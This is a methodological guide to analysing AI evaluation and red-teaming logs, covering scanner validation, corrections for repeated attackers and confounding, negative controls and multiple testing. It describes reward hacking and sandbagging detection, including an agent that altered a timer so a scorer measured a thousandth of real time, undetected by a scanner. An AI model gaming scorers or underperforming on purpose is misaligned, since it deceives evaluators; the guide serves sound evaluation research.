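The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Larger models missed fewer real differences, but their false positive rate was no lower than the smallest model's. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than labels from any language model, which suggests that the models' errors were often related to the groups being compared.

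The 26% probably overstates the rate of false findings. Baumann and colleagues treated a difference as absent whenever its p-value with the human labels was above 0.05, so a weak but real difference that reached significance only with the machine labels counted as a false positive. The false positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses whose human-label p-value was just above the threshold. But it also stayed high far from the threshold, where weak real differences are a less plausible explanation. The newest models in the study are now well out of date, and current ones probably make fewer labelling errors. Still, larger models in the study did no better, which is a reason to check for false positives instead of trusting a better model to prevent them.

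High accuracy did not prevent errors. The usual measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases flagged, and has a maximum of 1. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 but an overall risk of error of 50%. The risk was also no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed more with one another.

A researcher who wanted a significant result could have produced one for 70% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, by choosing among the seven best models and the available prompts. Each rubric or model an analyst tries therefore belongs in the query log.

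Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. Mixing human and machine labels without a statistical correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone cut it to about 10%. A correction called confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but corrections of this kind had a rate of missing real differences up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixtures. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk on average, at about 20%. Selecting the model that best matched the human labels helped by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o, and prompt style explained almost none of the variation in risk.

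Discarding the machine labels is less practical when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 would contain about one case. Evaluators who study rare behaviour usually need a scanner, so they have to measure its errors.

### Measuring the scanner's errors

The check has four steps.

1. Fix the rubric. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing it on transcripts that nobody used to refine it, because a rubric tuned to certain transcripts will look better on those than on the rest.
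2. Within each group that the claim compares, draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts. The flagged ones reveal false flags, and only the unflagged ones can reveal missed cases.
3. Have people label the sample without seeing the scanner's labels or knowing the hypothesis. They will notice that some transcripts are long, but they need not know that anyone expects length to matter.
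4. Compare the scanner's error rates between the groups. An overall error rate can hide the difference that matters.

Suppose the analyst applies this check to the false pattern about long transcripts, sampling 100 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts from each group. The labellers would confirm about 32 of the flagged short transcripts but only about 19 of the flagged long ones. Applying those rates to all the flags gives about 94 real cases among the short transcripts and 93 among the long ones, so the pattern disappears. A small team could also read every flagged transcript, since there are only 784.

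Missed cases are much harder to measure. The scanner misses five real cases in each group, so a sample of 200 unflagged transcripts would probably contain none. But even if the sample contains none, the group could have about 145 missed cases, more than the scanner found. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and reading what it flags. For example, someone looking for agents that cheat by searching the web could first flag all internet use. This concentrates the missed cases in a smaller set, although it will not find cases that both scanners miss.

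People who see the scanner's reasoning may be inclined to agree with it. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a language model flagged more passages than the researchers expected, given its high agreement with human labels on a test set. One of the researchers then checked 60 flagged passages for each category while reading the model's explanations, which the paper acknowledges may have influenced the judgements. In one common error, the model flagged passages that discussed a criterion without applying it. A refusal scanner could similarly flag a transcript in which a model explains its refusal policy but then helps.

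When a person and a scanner disagree, the person's label may be the wrong one. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit in which people trace each kind of disagreement to the model, the written rubric or the human labels. In both of its test applications, rewriting the faulty part of the rubric reduced the targeted errors. After any such change, the analyst needs a fresh sample to measure the new rubric's errors.

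### A refusal scanner with a near-perfect score

Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner to illustrate their seven-step procedure and compared its labels with a person's on 400 transcripts. The scanner's F1 score for telling refusals from non-refusals was 0.998, and 99.0% of its labels were right when all four grades of refusal counted. This is strong evidence that a language model can recognise refusals in these logs, but a difference in refusal rates could still be spurious.

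An F1 score depends on how common the behaviour is in the test sample. The scanner with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity would score 0.96 on a sample of 200 real cases and 200 others. On the full example database, where only 1% of transcripts are real cases, it would score 0.48. A high score on a sample with many refusals is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will label accurately in a log where refusals are rare.

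The score also combines all the models. An F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts means the scanner made only one or two errors, too few to compare error rates between models. Even if the sample included 100 non-refusals from one model and the scanner labeled them all correctly, its true rate of false flags for that model could be as high as 3%. A gap of 2 percentage points was enough to create the false pattern about long transcripts.

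The researcher provided the human labels, because Dubois and colleagues considered refusals fairly objective. For subjective behaviour, they recommend several labellers, who ideally don't know the scanner's output or the expected result. If the only labeller also helped write the rubric, their labels can show that the scanner follows their understanding of a refusal, but not that other people would share it.

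Finally, the researchers changed the rubric after the validation. They had noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. The change was sensible, but the 0.998 applies only to the earlier definition. They checked the new version against the same validation set, but this was not an independent test because that set had prompted the revision. The change could also affect the ranking of models, since a model that often gives up this way would now have a higher refusal rate.

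### Harder behaviours

Refusals are usually explicit, but cheating and deliberate underperformance often are not. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, built a data set called MALT to test how well scanners detect such behaviour. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. People reviewed 2,690 of them, including 1,676 that showed a behaviour of interest. METR presumed the other 8,229 were harmless but estimated that about 6% of these, nearly 500 transcripts, were mislabelled.

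METR set its scanners to wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, about as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that setting, the best scanner for reward hacking, which means exploiting a task in an unintended way to get a good score, caught 87% of cases. The best one for sandbagging, or intentional underperformance, caught 78%. If a behaviour occurred in 1% of the transcripts in the example database, a scanner as accurate as the reward-hacking one would produce 174 true flags and 990 false ones, so 15% of its flags would be correct.

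Some of the missed cases were obvious to a person. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster, and it altered the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the real time. The scanner scored the run 0 out of 10 for suspicion and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

In the MALT results, hiding the agents' written reasoning made scanners worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly affected their detection of reward hacking, which tends to be visible in an agent's code. If logs include the reasoning of some models but not others, an analyst could find more sandbagging in the models with visible reasoning simply because the scanner had more to read.

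These accuracy figures may not carry over to other logs. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed a model to underperform and then edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. The resulting cases are often obvious, and real ones could be subtler. METR also found many of its natural examples through keywords and unusual scores, so it warns against using how often a label appears in MALT to estimate how often the behaviour really occurs.

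### Correcting the rates with human labels

An analyst who has measured a scanner's errors can correct for them. One method, prediction-powered inference, combines machine labels for a large set of transcripts with human labels for a small random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for a yes-or-no label, which in words is

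estimated rate = flag rate in the transcripts without human labels − average of (scanner's label − human label) in the sample

where each label is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the scanner flags 2.9% of the example database. People label a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, of which the scanner flagged 29, and find 10 real cases. The average difference between the scanner's labels and theirs is 19/1,000, or 1.9 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 2.9% − 1.9% = 1.0%.

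The method works however bad the scanner is, provided that the human labels are correct and the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the same population as the rest. If people label only transcripts that look interesting, the correction will be wrong. A stratified sample is acceptable if the analyst weights each label by the number of transcripts it represents. Baumann and colleagues tested a related method, design-based supervised learning, which allows unequal sampling as long as every transcript has a known chance of selection above zero. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* names free packages for both methods, ppi_py and dsl.

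The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. A version called PPI++ gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) for a sample of 1,000 human labels from the example database, calculated with Chen and colleagues' formulas. The scanner again has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

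| True rate of the behaviour | Human labels alone | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 points | 0.46 points | 0.27 points |
| 5% | 0.69 points | 0.49 points | 0.42 points |

At a rate of 5%, the machine labels help, since even the basic method is as precise as using nearly 2,000 human labels alone. At 1%, most of the scanner's flags are false, so the basic method is less precise than using the human labels alone, though PPI++ is still slightly more precise.

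The analyst has to apply the correction separately in each group to check a difference between them. With human labels for 1,000 random short transcripts and 1,000 random long ones, PPI++ would typically estimate a difference close to zero, give or take about 0.8 points. This would rule out the false difference of 2 points, but the analyst would probably miss a real difference of half a point.

Applying the same correction to both groups can make the result worse. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges, takes the scanner's sensitivity and specificity as inputs.

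estimated rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the analyst measures the scanner's errors on short transcripts only and uses them to correct both groups. The corrected rate is right for short transcripts (1.0%) but too high for long ones (3.1%). The false difference grows from 2.0 to 2.1 points and now appears to have survived a correction for scanner errors. With a poor scanner, the correction divides by a smaller number and exaggerates the difference more. In Fiedler's biology test, using the same correction for both models produced a confident result favouring the less accurate one.

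It is easy to assume that error rates are constant because labels are expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this formula to correct an AI judge's labels for 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The paper estimated sensitivity from 70 pairs and specificity from 94, and it lists constant error rates across the full set as an assumption of the method.

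### Whether checking judges leads to a regress

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that if evaluators need a language model to read the logs before they can trust an AI agent's score, they may need another model to check the first, and so on. They answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still judge transcripts competently.

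This is a good reason to expect a judge's labels to be useful, but it does not show that a second judge can validate the first. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for faulty tasks among the 50 in the simulated airline benchmark, and both models flagged 29 of the same tasks. The human reviewers had found no fault in at least six of those. An analyst who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have accepted these errors.

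Human labels on a random sample can stop the regress with a manageable amount of work, because the sample needed for a given precision hardly grows with the size of the log. People make mistakes too. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks, and the two teams agreed on only 41. But occasional errors that are equally common in both groups being compared tend to weaken a difference between them rather than create one. So it is more important that labellers don't know the hypothesis than that they are always right.

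For some behaviours, a person reading the transcript cannot supply the right label either. METR warns that skilled sandbagging might look exactly like the work of a weaker model. Evaluators can instead test a scanner on runs in which they told the model to underperform, as METR did, because they already know the right label for those runs. This test measures how well the scanner detects sandbagging on instruction, and the scanner could be much less sensitive to sandbagging that nobody asked for.

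## Allowing for repeated attackers, shared prompts and unequal comparisons

Each of the 200 attackers in the example database wrote 100 of its 20,000 transcripts, so the transcripts are not independent observations, even with perfect labels. People reuse tricks that suit them, which makes results from the same attacker more alike than results from different attackers. Transcripts that share a prompt template or a task are also more alike. A test that treats all the transcripts as independent overstates the amount of evidence and produces p-values that are too small.

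### The design effect

The within-attacker correlation, written *ρ*, measures how similar one attacker's results are to each other. It is 0 if all attackers have the same underlying success rate, and 1 if each attacker either always succeeds or always fails. A small value can reflect large differences in skill. Suppose 40 strong attackers in the example database succeed in 15% of their attempts and the other 160 succeed in 2.5%, which gives the overall rate of 5%. The correlation is then only about 0.05.

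The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of an estimate. If each attacker contributes *m* transcripts, and the feature under study is the same in all of them, the formula is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 transcripts per cluster and a correlation of 0.05 within clusters, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Dividing the 20,000 transcripts by 5.95 gives an effective sample size of about 3,360.

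Suppose half of the attackers write their messages with software and half write them by hand. Of the 10,000 transcripts in the software group, 546 end in harmful compliance, compared with 454 of the 10,000 in the other group. The standard comparison gives a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.003. But the true variance is 5.95 times as large as this comparison assumes, which makes the standard error about 2.4 times as large. The z-score falls to 1.2, and the p-value rises to about 0.22.

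Ignoring the correlation within attackers does more harm when an analyst searches many features. If a feature is constant within each attacker and makes no difference, a test that ignores the correlation gives a p-value below 0.05 about 42% of the time. An analyst who tried 100 such features would expect about 42 false findings, compared with five from a test that accounted for the correlation.

Collecting more transcripts from the same people hardly helps. If each of the 200 attackers wrote 1,000 messages, the effective sample would rise only to about 3,930, and it could never exceed 4,000. Recruiting another 200 attackers to write 100 messages each would double the effective sample from about 3,360 to about 6,720.

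In real logs, a few people often contribute most of the data. Dziemian and colleagues report that the 50 most active of their 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. When contributions are unequal, *m* becomes the number of attempts by the same person, averaged over all attempts. In their competition, this average would be about 4,200 even if activity were split equally within the top 50 and equally among the rest. With a correlation of 0.05, the 271,588 attempts would then be equivalent to only about 1,300 independent ones.

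The design effect is smaller for a feature that varies within each attacker's transcripts. It is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* × *ρ*<sub>x</sub>, where *ρ*<sub>x</sub> measures how similar one attacker's transcripts are in that feature. If every attacker mentions deadlines at random and equally often, *ρ*<sub>x</sub> is 0 and the ordinary test is about right. If *ρ*<sub>x</sub> is 0.2, the design effect in the example database is about 2.

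The right grouping depends on the claim. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for attacks on agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, and a rate of 2.51% for coding agents. The interval is about the width expected from 90,000 independent attempts. But the comparison covers only 18 tool-use scenarios and 15 coding scenarios. If success rates had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across scenarios of the same kind, a gap of 2.3 points between the two averages would have a p-value of about 0.1.

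The narrow interval could still be reasonable for a claim about those particular scenarios. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its summary of the work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about AI safety usually concern new tasks and new attackers, so they need the wider interval.

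### Choosing a correction

Removing duplicates suits a log in which people submitted the same text many times. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so a copy with one changed character counted as new. Their curated set of successful attacks included 63 near-copies of one template, all written by the same person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. They left repeated strategies in the data because they saw no clearly right way to remove them.

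An analyst who removes near-copies must choose which one to keep without looking at the outcome. Keeping the one copy that worked and discarding ten that failed would turn a success rate of 9% into 100%. Repeated runs of one prompt add some information because a model's replies vary, so averaging their results is better than deleting them.

Clustered standard errors suit a log with many attackers or tasks and one main kind of grouping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted the method from the social sciences for AI evaluations. With *s* for a transcript's score, *s̄* for the average score and *n* for the number of transcripts, the formula is

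clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*)

where the variances are squared standard errors, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different transcripts from the same group. If members of a group tend to score above or below average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With groups of equal size, the result matches the design-effect formula, but the analyst does not have to know the correlation beforehand.

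Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What grouped questions share | Clustered standard error relative to the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 times |
| MGSM | The same question in different languages | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 times |

DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, yet their corrections for clustering differ greatly, so an analyst should calculate the correction for each log. The method becomes unreliable with few groups, and an analyst could not use it to generalize from the four models in the example database to all models. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for clustered and paired comparisons.

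A paired comparison is useful when two models faced the same tasks or the same people. The analyst averages the differences within each pair. As *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains, this cancels the noise that both sides share. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

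Hierarchical models suit logs with several layers of grouping or very uneven amounts of data. They estimate a rate for each attacker while assuming that all the attackers' rates come from one distribution. This moves each estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when there is less data. With a correlation of 0.05, the estimated rate for an attacker in the example database would be about 22% after 25 successes in 100 attempts, but about 8.5% after one success in four.

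Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind, at UK AISI. In one example, they estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. Their estimate of overall performance was midway between the scores for the two subjects. Which figure is better depends on how much weight each subject should have. The accompanying software, also called *HiBayES*, analyses logs from Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework.

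Luettgau and colleagues argue that Miller's approach is insufficient because it makes assumptions that evaluation data often violate and needs roughly 20 to 30 results per group, when a single task for an advanced agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. This objection is strong for small agent tests but weak for a log with 200 attackers. Hierarchical models also require more choices, including a prior (a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data), and more checks that the calculation has worked.

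They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky when data are sparse. A model with very few transcripts has a wide interval that may contain almost any other, so the rule could lead them to treat a lack of data as evidence of equality.

Hierarchical models are also useful when people provide the ratings. *LearnLM* (2024), a Google study of AI tutoring, used them because the same people had tested each system several times.

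Shuffling suits an analyst who wants to make few assumptions or has an unusual measure. To test whether writing messages with software matters, the analyst randomly reassigns the labels "software" and "by hand" among attackers, keeping each person's 100 transcripts together, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one, which would be about 0.22 in the example. Shuffling the labels among individual transcripts would wrongly give about 0.003, because it would break up each attacker's results.

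If a feature varies within attackers, the analyst can instead shuffle it among each person's own transcripts. This would remove the false deadline pattern in the example database, because the skilled attacker mentioned a deadline in every attempt and so has no attempts without one for comparison. Shuffling between attackers needs a reasonable number of them. With three in each group, only 20 arrangements are possible, so a two-sided p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

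### When stronger attackers choose one model

These corrections widen the uncertainty around a difference, but they do not remove bias. A comparison is confounded when something other than the condition under study differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. In red-teaming data, the confounder is often the attackers' skill.

Suppose models A and B in the example database are equally robust. The 40 strong attackers succeed in 15% of their attempts on either model, and the other 160 succeed in 2.5%. However, the strong attackers spend more of their time on model A.

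| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by strong attackers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Successes (15%) | 300 | 60 |
| Attempts by other attackers | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Successes (2.5%) | 75 | 115 |
| All attempts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overall success rate | 7.5% | 3.5% |

Model A appears more than twice as vulnerable, with a z-score of almost 9 in the standard test. Comparing attackers of similar skill removes the difference. The analyst could also calculate each model's rate as if strong attackers had made 20% of the attempts on it, which gives 5% for both. Both methods require a measure of skill that does not depend on the results being compared, such as each person's success against the other two models.

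Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit this problem by hiding the models' names, giving each participant a different set of false names and making the default choice of model effectively random. They also found that most models attracted 130 to 160 participants, with no clear link between the number of participants and the success rate. They concluded that the differences in robustness came from the models. The number of participants is weak evidence for this, because all 200 attackers in the invented case could have tried both models and the comparison would still be skewed if the strong attackers tried model A more often.

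The rerun of old attacks is better evidence because it removes the attackers' choice of target. The researchers tried 2,679 previously successful attacks on every model, leaving out some for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in both the competition (0.5%) and the rerun (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate in the competition (8.5%), but its 45% in the rerun was below the rates for Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The rerun therefore supports the competition's finding about the most robust model more strongly than its finding about the least robust. The rerun is also biased, because every attack had already worked on at least one model, and most came from successes against the less robust models.

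Attackers also improve with practice, so a model that joins a competition late faces more experienced opponents, as OpenAI's o3 did in 2025. Both competitions introduced new scenarios in stages. A change in success rates over time could therefore reflect better attackers, different tasks or a change in the model. Comparing models only on the same scenarios in the same week removes much of this ambiguity.

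People who stop when they succeed create another false pattern. Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of success and everyone keeps trying until they succeed. Among people who made ten attempts or fewer, about 20% of attempts would succeed, compared with about 3% among those who made more. An analyst might wrongly conclude that persistence makes attacks less effective. To avoid this, the analyst can compare the success rate of everyone's first attempts with that of second attempts by those still trying, and so on.

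Prize rules also affect the data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a $171,800 prize pool that rewarded the number of successes, speed and being the first to break a target. Rewards for number and speed encourage people to reuse a working template on easy targets, while a reward for being first encourages them to attack targets that nobody has broken. If the rules change partway through, the mix of attacks may change too. Randomly assigning attackers to models would prevent most of these problems, but evaluators have to arrange that before collecting the data.

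### Negative controls in drug-safety research

An analyst cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded, but a negative control can reveal one. A negative control is a question whose true answer is known to be no, which the analyst tests in the same way as the question of interest. If the result keeps coming out as yes, the method is biased. For example, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a comparison of two blood thinners that used ingrown nails as a negative control, because neither drug should cause them.

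Drug-safety researchers face much the same problem as analysts of red-teaming logs, because doctors and patients choose treatments for reasons that also affect health. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) measured how badly this distorts p-values. They recreated three published analyses using large databases of medical records and insurance claims. One, a cohort study, compared liver injury in people taking the tuberculosis drug isoniazid with liver injury in similar patients taking other drugs. The other two examined whether the antidepressant sertraline causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract. A case–control study compared the past drug use of people with and without bleeding, and a self-controlled study compared periods when the same person was on and off the drug.

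The researchers then ran each analysis on drugs they believed did not cause the outcome. They excluded a drug if its official label listed the outcome, if a reference book on drug-induced disease named the drug as a cause, or if published studies had linked the two. About 5% of the remaining drugs should have had p-values below 0.05.

| Study design | Negative controls | Significant with ordinary p-values | Significant after calibration |
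|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Case–control | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| Self-controlled | 46 | 33 | 3 |

The self-controlled result is a warning for log analysts, because comparing one attacker's own transcripts is a similar design. This design controls for stable differences between people, but not for changes in what each person does over time.

To calibrate the p-values, Schuemie and colleagues assumed that the bias in each analysis came from a normal distribution, and they estimated its mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ* from the negative controls. The calibrated test uses

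*z* = (estimate − *μ*) / √(*τ*² + standard error²)

An ordinary test sets both *μ* and *τ* to zero. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not *τ*, so more data cannot make a small, possibly biased difference look certain.

In the case–control study, the odds of bleeding were 2.2 times as high with sertraline, and the ordinary p-value was below 0.001. But the negative controls, which are drugs that do not cause bleeding, had an average bias equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline looked no worse than they did. Its calibrated p-value was 0.71. The finding for isoniazid remained significant after calibration, with an odds ratio of 4.0 and a calibrated p-value of 0.01.

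They also applied the method to results from the abstracts of 4,970 medical studies, 82% of which were statistically significant. Even with the smallest bias they considered, that share fell to 38%, so at least 54% of the significant results were no longer significant. This figure is less certain than the results for the negative controls, because the researchers assumed the amount of bias in the medical studies instead of measuring it.

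### Objections to calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, called routine use of the method premature. The method works only if the negative controls show the distribution of bias that applies to the question of interest, and nobody knows how often they do. In their simulations, mild violations of the assumptions made the test too conservative, while severe ones led to too many false findings. Calibration also made real effects much harder to detect.

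Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, replied that the simulations were unrealistic. In one of them, they said, every negative control had a similar, very large bias, which would lead any sensible researcher to abandon the analysis. They defended the method with a check that calibrates each negative control using all the others. About 5% of the controls then come out significant, as they should. They acknowledged that they had no evidence that the method works as well for questions outside the set of controls.

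They accepted the loss of power but attributed it to biased data. In one crude comparison of two painkillers, no ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could have been significant after calibration, however large the sample. When they matched similar patients, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. This is a good reason to use negative controls to improve an analysis before using them to correct its p-values.

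Calibration depends most on the quality of the controls. In simulations with an unmeasured confounder, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* found that calibration helped greatly with suitable controls but hardly at all with unsuitable ones. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a nutrition study, where other foods make good controls but the last digit of a person's postcode does not, because it is random and so carries none of the bias. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, warns that some supposed controls may have real effects or biases of their own, and proposes a method that tolerates some such controls.

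### Negative controls for an evaluation log

To judge a difference between two models, the analyst can check how much one model's results change over time. Suppose a fixed version of a model faced the same scenarios in the first and last weeks of a competition, and attacks succeeded 4% of the time in the first week and 6% in the last. Since the model did not change, the 2-point difference probably reflects attackers gaining experience or a change in who was attacking. A 2-point gap between that model and one that joined in the last week would then be weak evidence of a difference in robustness.

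A claim about the wording of messages needs controls that the model cannot see, such as when an attacker joined the platform or the hour they sent the message. These cannot directly change the model's reply, but they may be related to the attacker's skill. If people who joined early succeed more often, the analyst should suspect that other differences between messages also reflect who wrote them. The first letter of a username, like the postcode digit, is a poor control for skill. But it can still reveal a test that ignores repeated attackers, because it is the same in all of a person's transcripts. In the example database, about eight of 20 such meaningless features would be significant with the ordinary test, compared with one with a valid test.

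The third control checks the scanner. The analyst copies 1,000 transcripts that mention a deadline and 1,000 that do not, replaces every model reply with the same refusal, and deletes any tool calls, so that none of the copies contains harmful compliance. If the scanner still flags more copies with deadlines than without, it is reacting to the attacker's words. This control detects false flags but not missed cases.

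With enough controls, an analyst could also calibrate p-values. Suppose 30 features that the model cannot see show no bias on average, but the bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The original deadline difference was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. Allowing for the variation in bias would raise its p-value from 0.03 to about 0.24. Few logs record 30 suitable features, and three or four are too few to estimate how much the bias varies. Negative controls are therefore usually more useful as a warning, and the analyst should decide before running them what result would count as a failure. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for medical researchers, includes a checklist that suggests how to set such thresholds.

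## Correcting for the number of questions asked

If the labels are accurate and the test accounts for repeated attackers, a p-value fairly measures the evidence for one pattern, but it doesn't reflect how many other patterns the analyst tried. Multiple-testing procedures correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of questions grows. They differ in which error they limit and in what they assume about how the tests are related.

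### Four procedures applied to one list

Suppose the analyst of the example database tests ten features of the attackers' messages, such as a mention of a deadline or a claim to be a nurse, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Seven are below 0.05. The table lists each procedure's threshold for each p-value, with an asterisk where the analyst can declare a finding.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni, 5% | Holm, 5% | Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% |
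|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005* | 0.0050* | 0.0034* | 0.01* |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005* | 0.0056* | 0.0068* | 0.02* |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.0102* | 0.03* |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.0137* | 0.04* |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.0171 | 0.05* |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 | 0.06* |
| 7 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.0239 | 0.07* |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.0273 | 0.08 |
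| 9 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.0307 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.0341 | 0.10 |
| Findings | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the target error rate by the number of tests, so with ten tests and a 5% target, each test uses a threshold of 0.5%. A pattern that isn't real then has at most a 0.5% chance of passing. The chance of one or more false findings, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these chances, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

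Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, also without assumptions about how the tests are related. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm never gives fewer findings than Bonferroni and sometimes gives more. Both give two findings here, but with a 10% target Bonferroni would give three and Holm four.

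The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead. With *K* tests and a target *α*, the analyst looks for the largest rank *k* at which

*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ *kα* / *K*

and declares the *k* smallest p-values to be findings, even if one of them missed its own threshold. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, set out what this guarantees. If the tests are independent or positively related in a certain sense, the FDR is at most *α* multiplied by the share of tested patterns that are absent. Roughly, the condition is that a low p-value for one absent pattern must not make low p-values elsewhere less likely. Two overlapping features, such as "mentions a deadline" and "sounds urgent", may well meet it. Comparisons of each model with the average of the others may not, since one model can look unusually weak only if the rest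 look stronger.

The 2001 Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure does not require the condition. It divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*, which is about 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 1,000. Its first threshold in the table is lower than Bonferroni's, so it can give fewer findings when only one or two patterns are strong.

Whether this extra protection is worthwhile depends on how badly Benjamini–Hochberg fails when the tests are related in other ways. With a 10% target and 1,000 tests related in these ways, the procedure guarantees only that the FDR is at most 75%. But Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, notes that the procedure appears to be valid in practice for many kinds of data that do not meet the condition. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore a reasonable default for a list of leads.

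Two recent papers improve on the older procedures without weakening error control. Goeman's "closed" version of Benjamini–Hochberg never gives fewer findings than the original under the same condition. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Benjamini–Yekutieli. The table compares the number of findings at a 5% target on four data sets that statisticians often use as test cases.

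| Tests in the data set | Benjamini–Hochberg | Closed version | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Closed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 34 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 4,289 | 767 | 801 | 129 | 145 |
| 7,128 | 1,249 | 1,275 | 617 | 648 |

The gains are largest where many patterns are real, so a search with few real patterns would benefit little.

A 10% false discovery rate (FDR) can mislead readers because it is an average over many searches, and individual searches vary widely when their tests are related. If each search tested ten wordings of the same pattern, the pattern was absent from the logs, and all ten tests always gave the same p-value, 90% of searches would report nothing and 10% would report ten false findings.

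The 10% also applies to the list as a whole, and the weakest findings on it are less reliable. In the earlier search of 1,000 questions, 50 patterns are real and equally strong, and a test at the 0.05 threshold has 60% power. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% would give about six findings. On average, 9.5% of them would be false, but a finding that only just passed would be false about 19% of the time.

Finally, the guarantee does not cover a subset that someone later picks from the list. If two of 20 findings are false and a manager picks the five that concern one product, both false ones could be among them. Xu and colleagues show that their closed procedures can control the FDR for many possible selections at once, so an analyst can choose among those selections after seeing the data.

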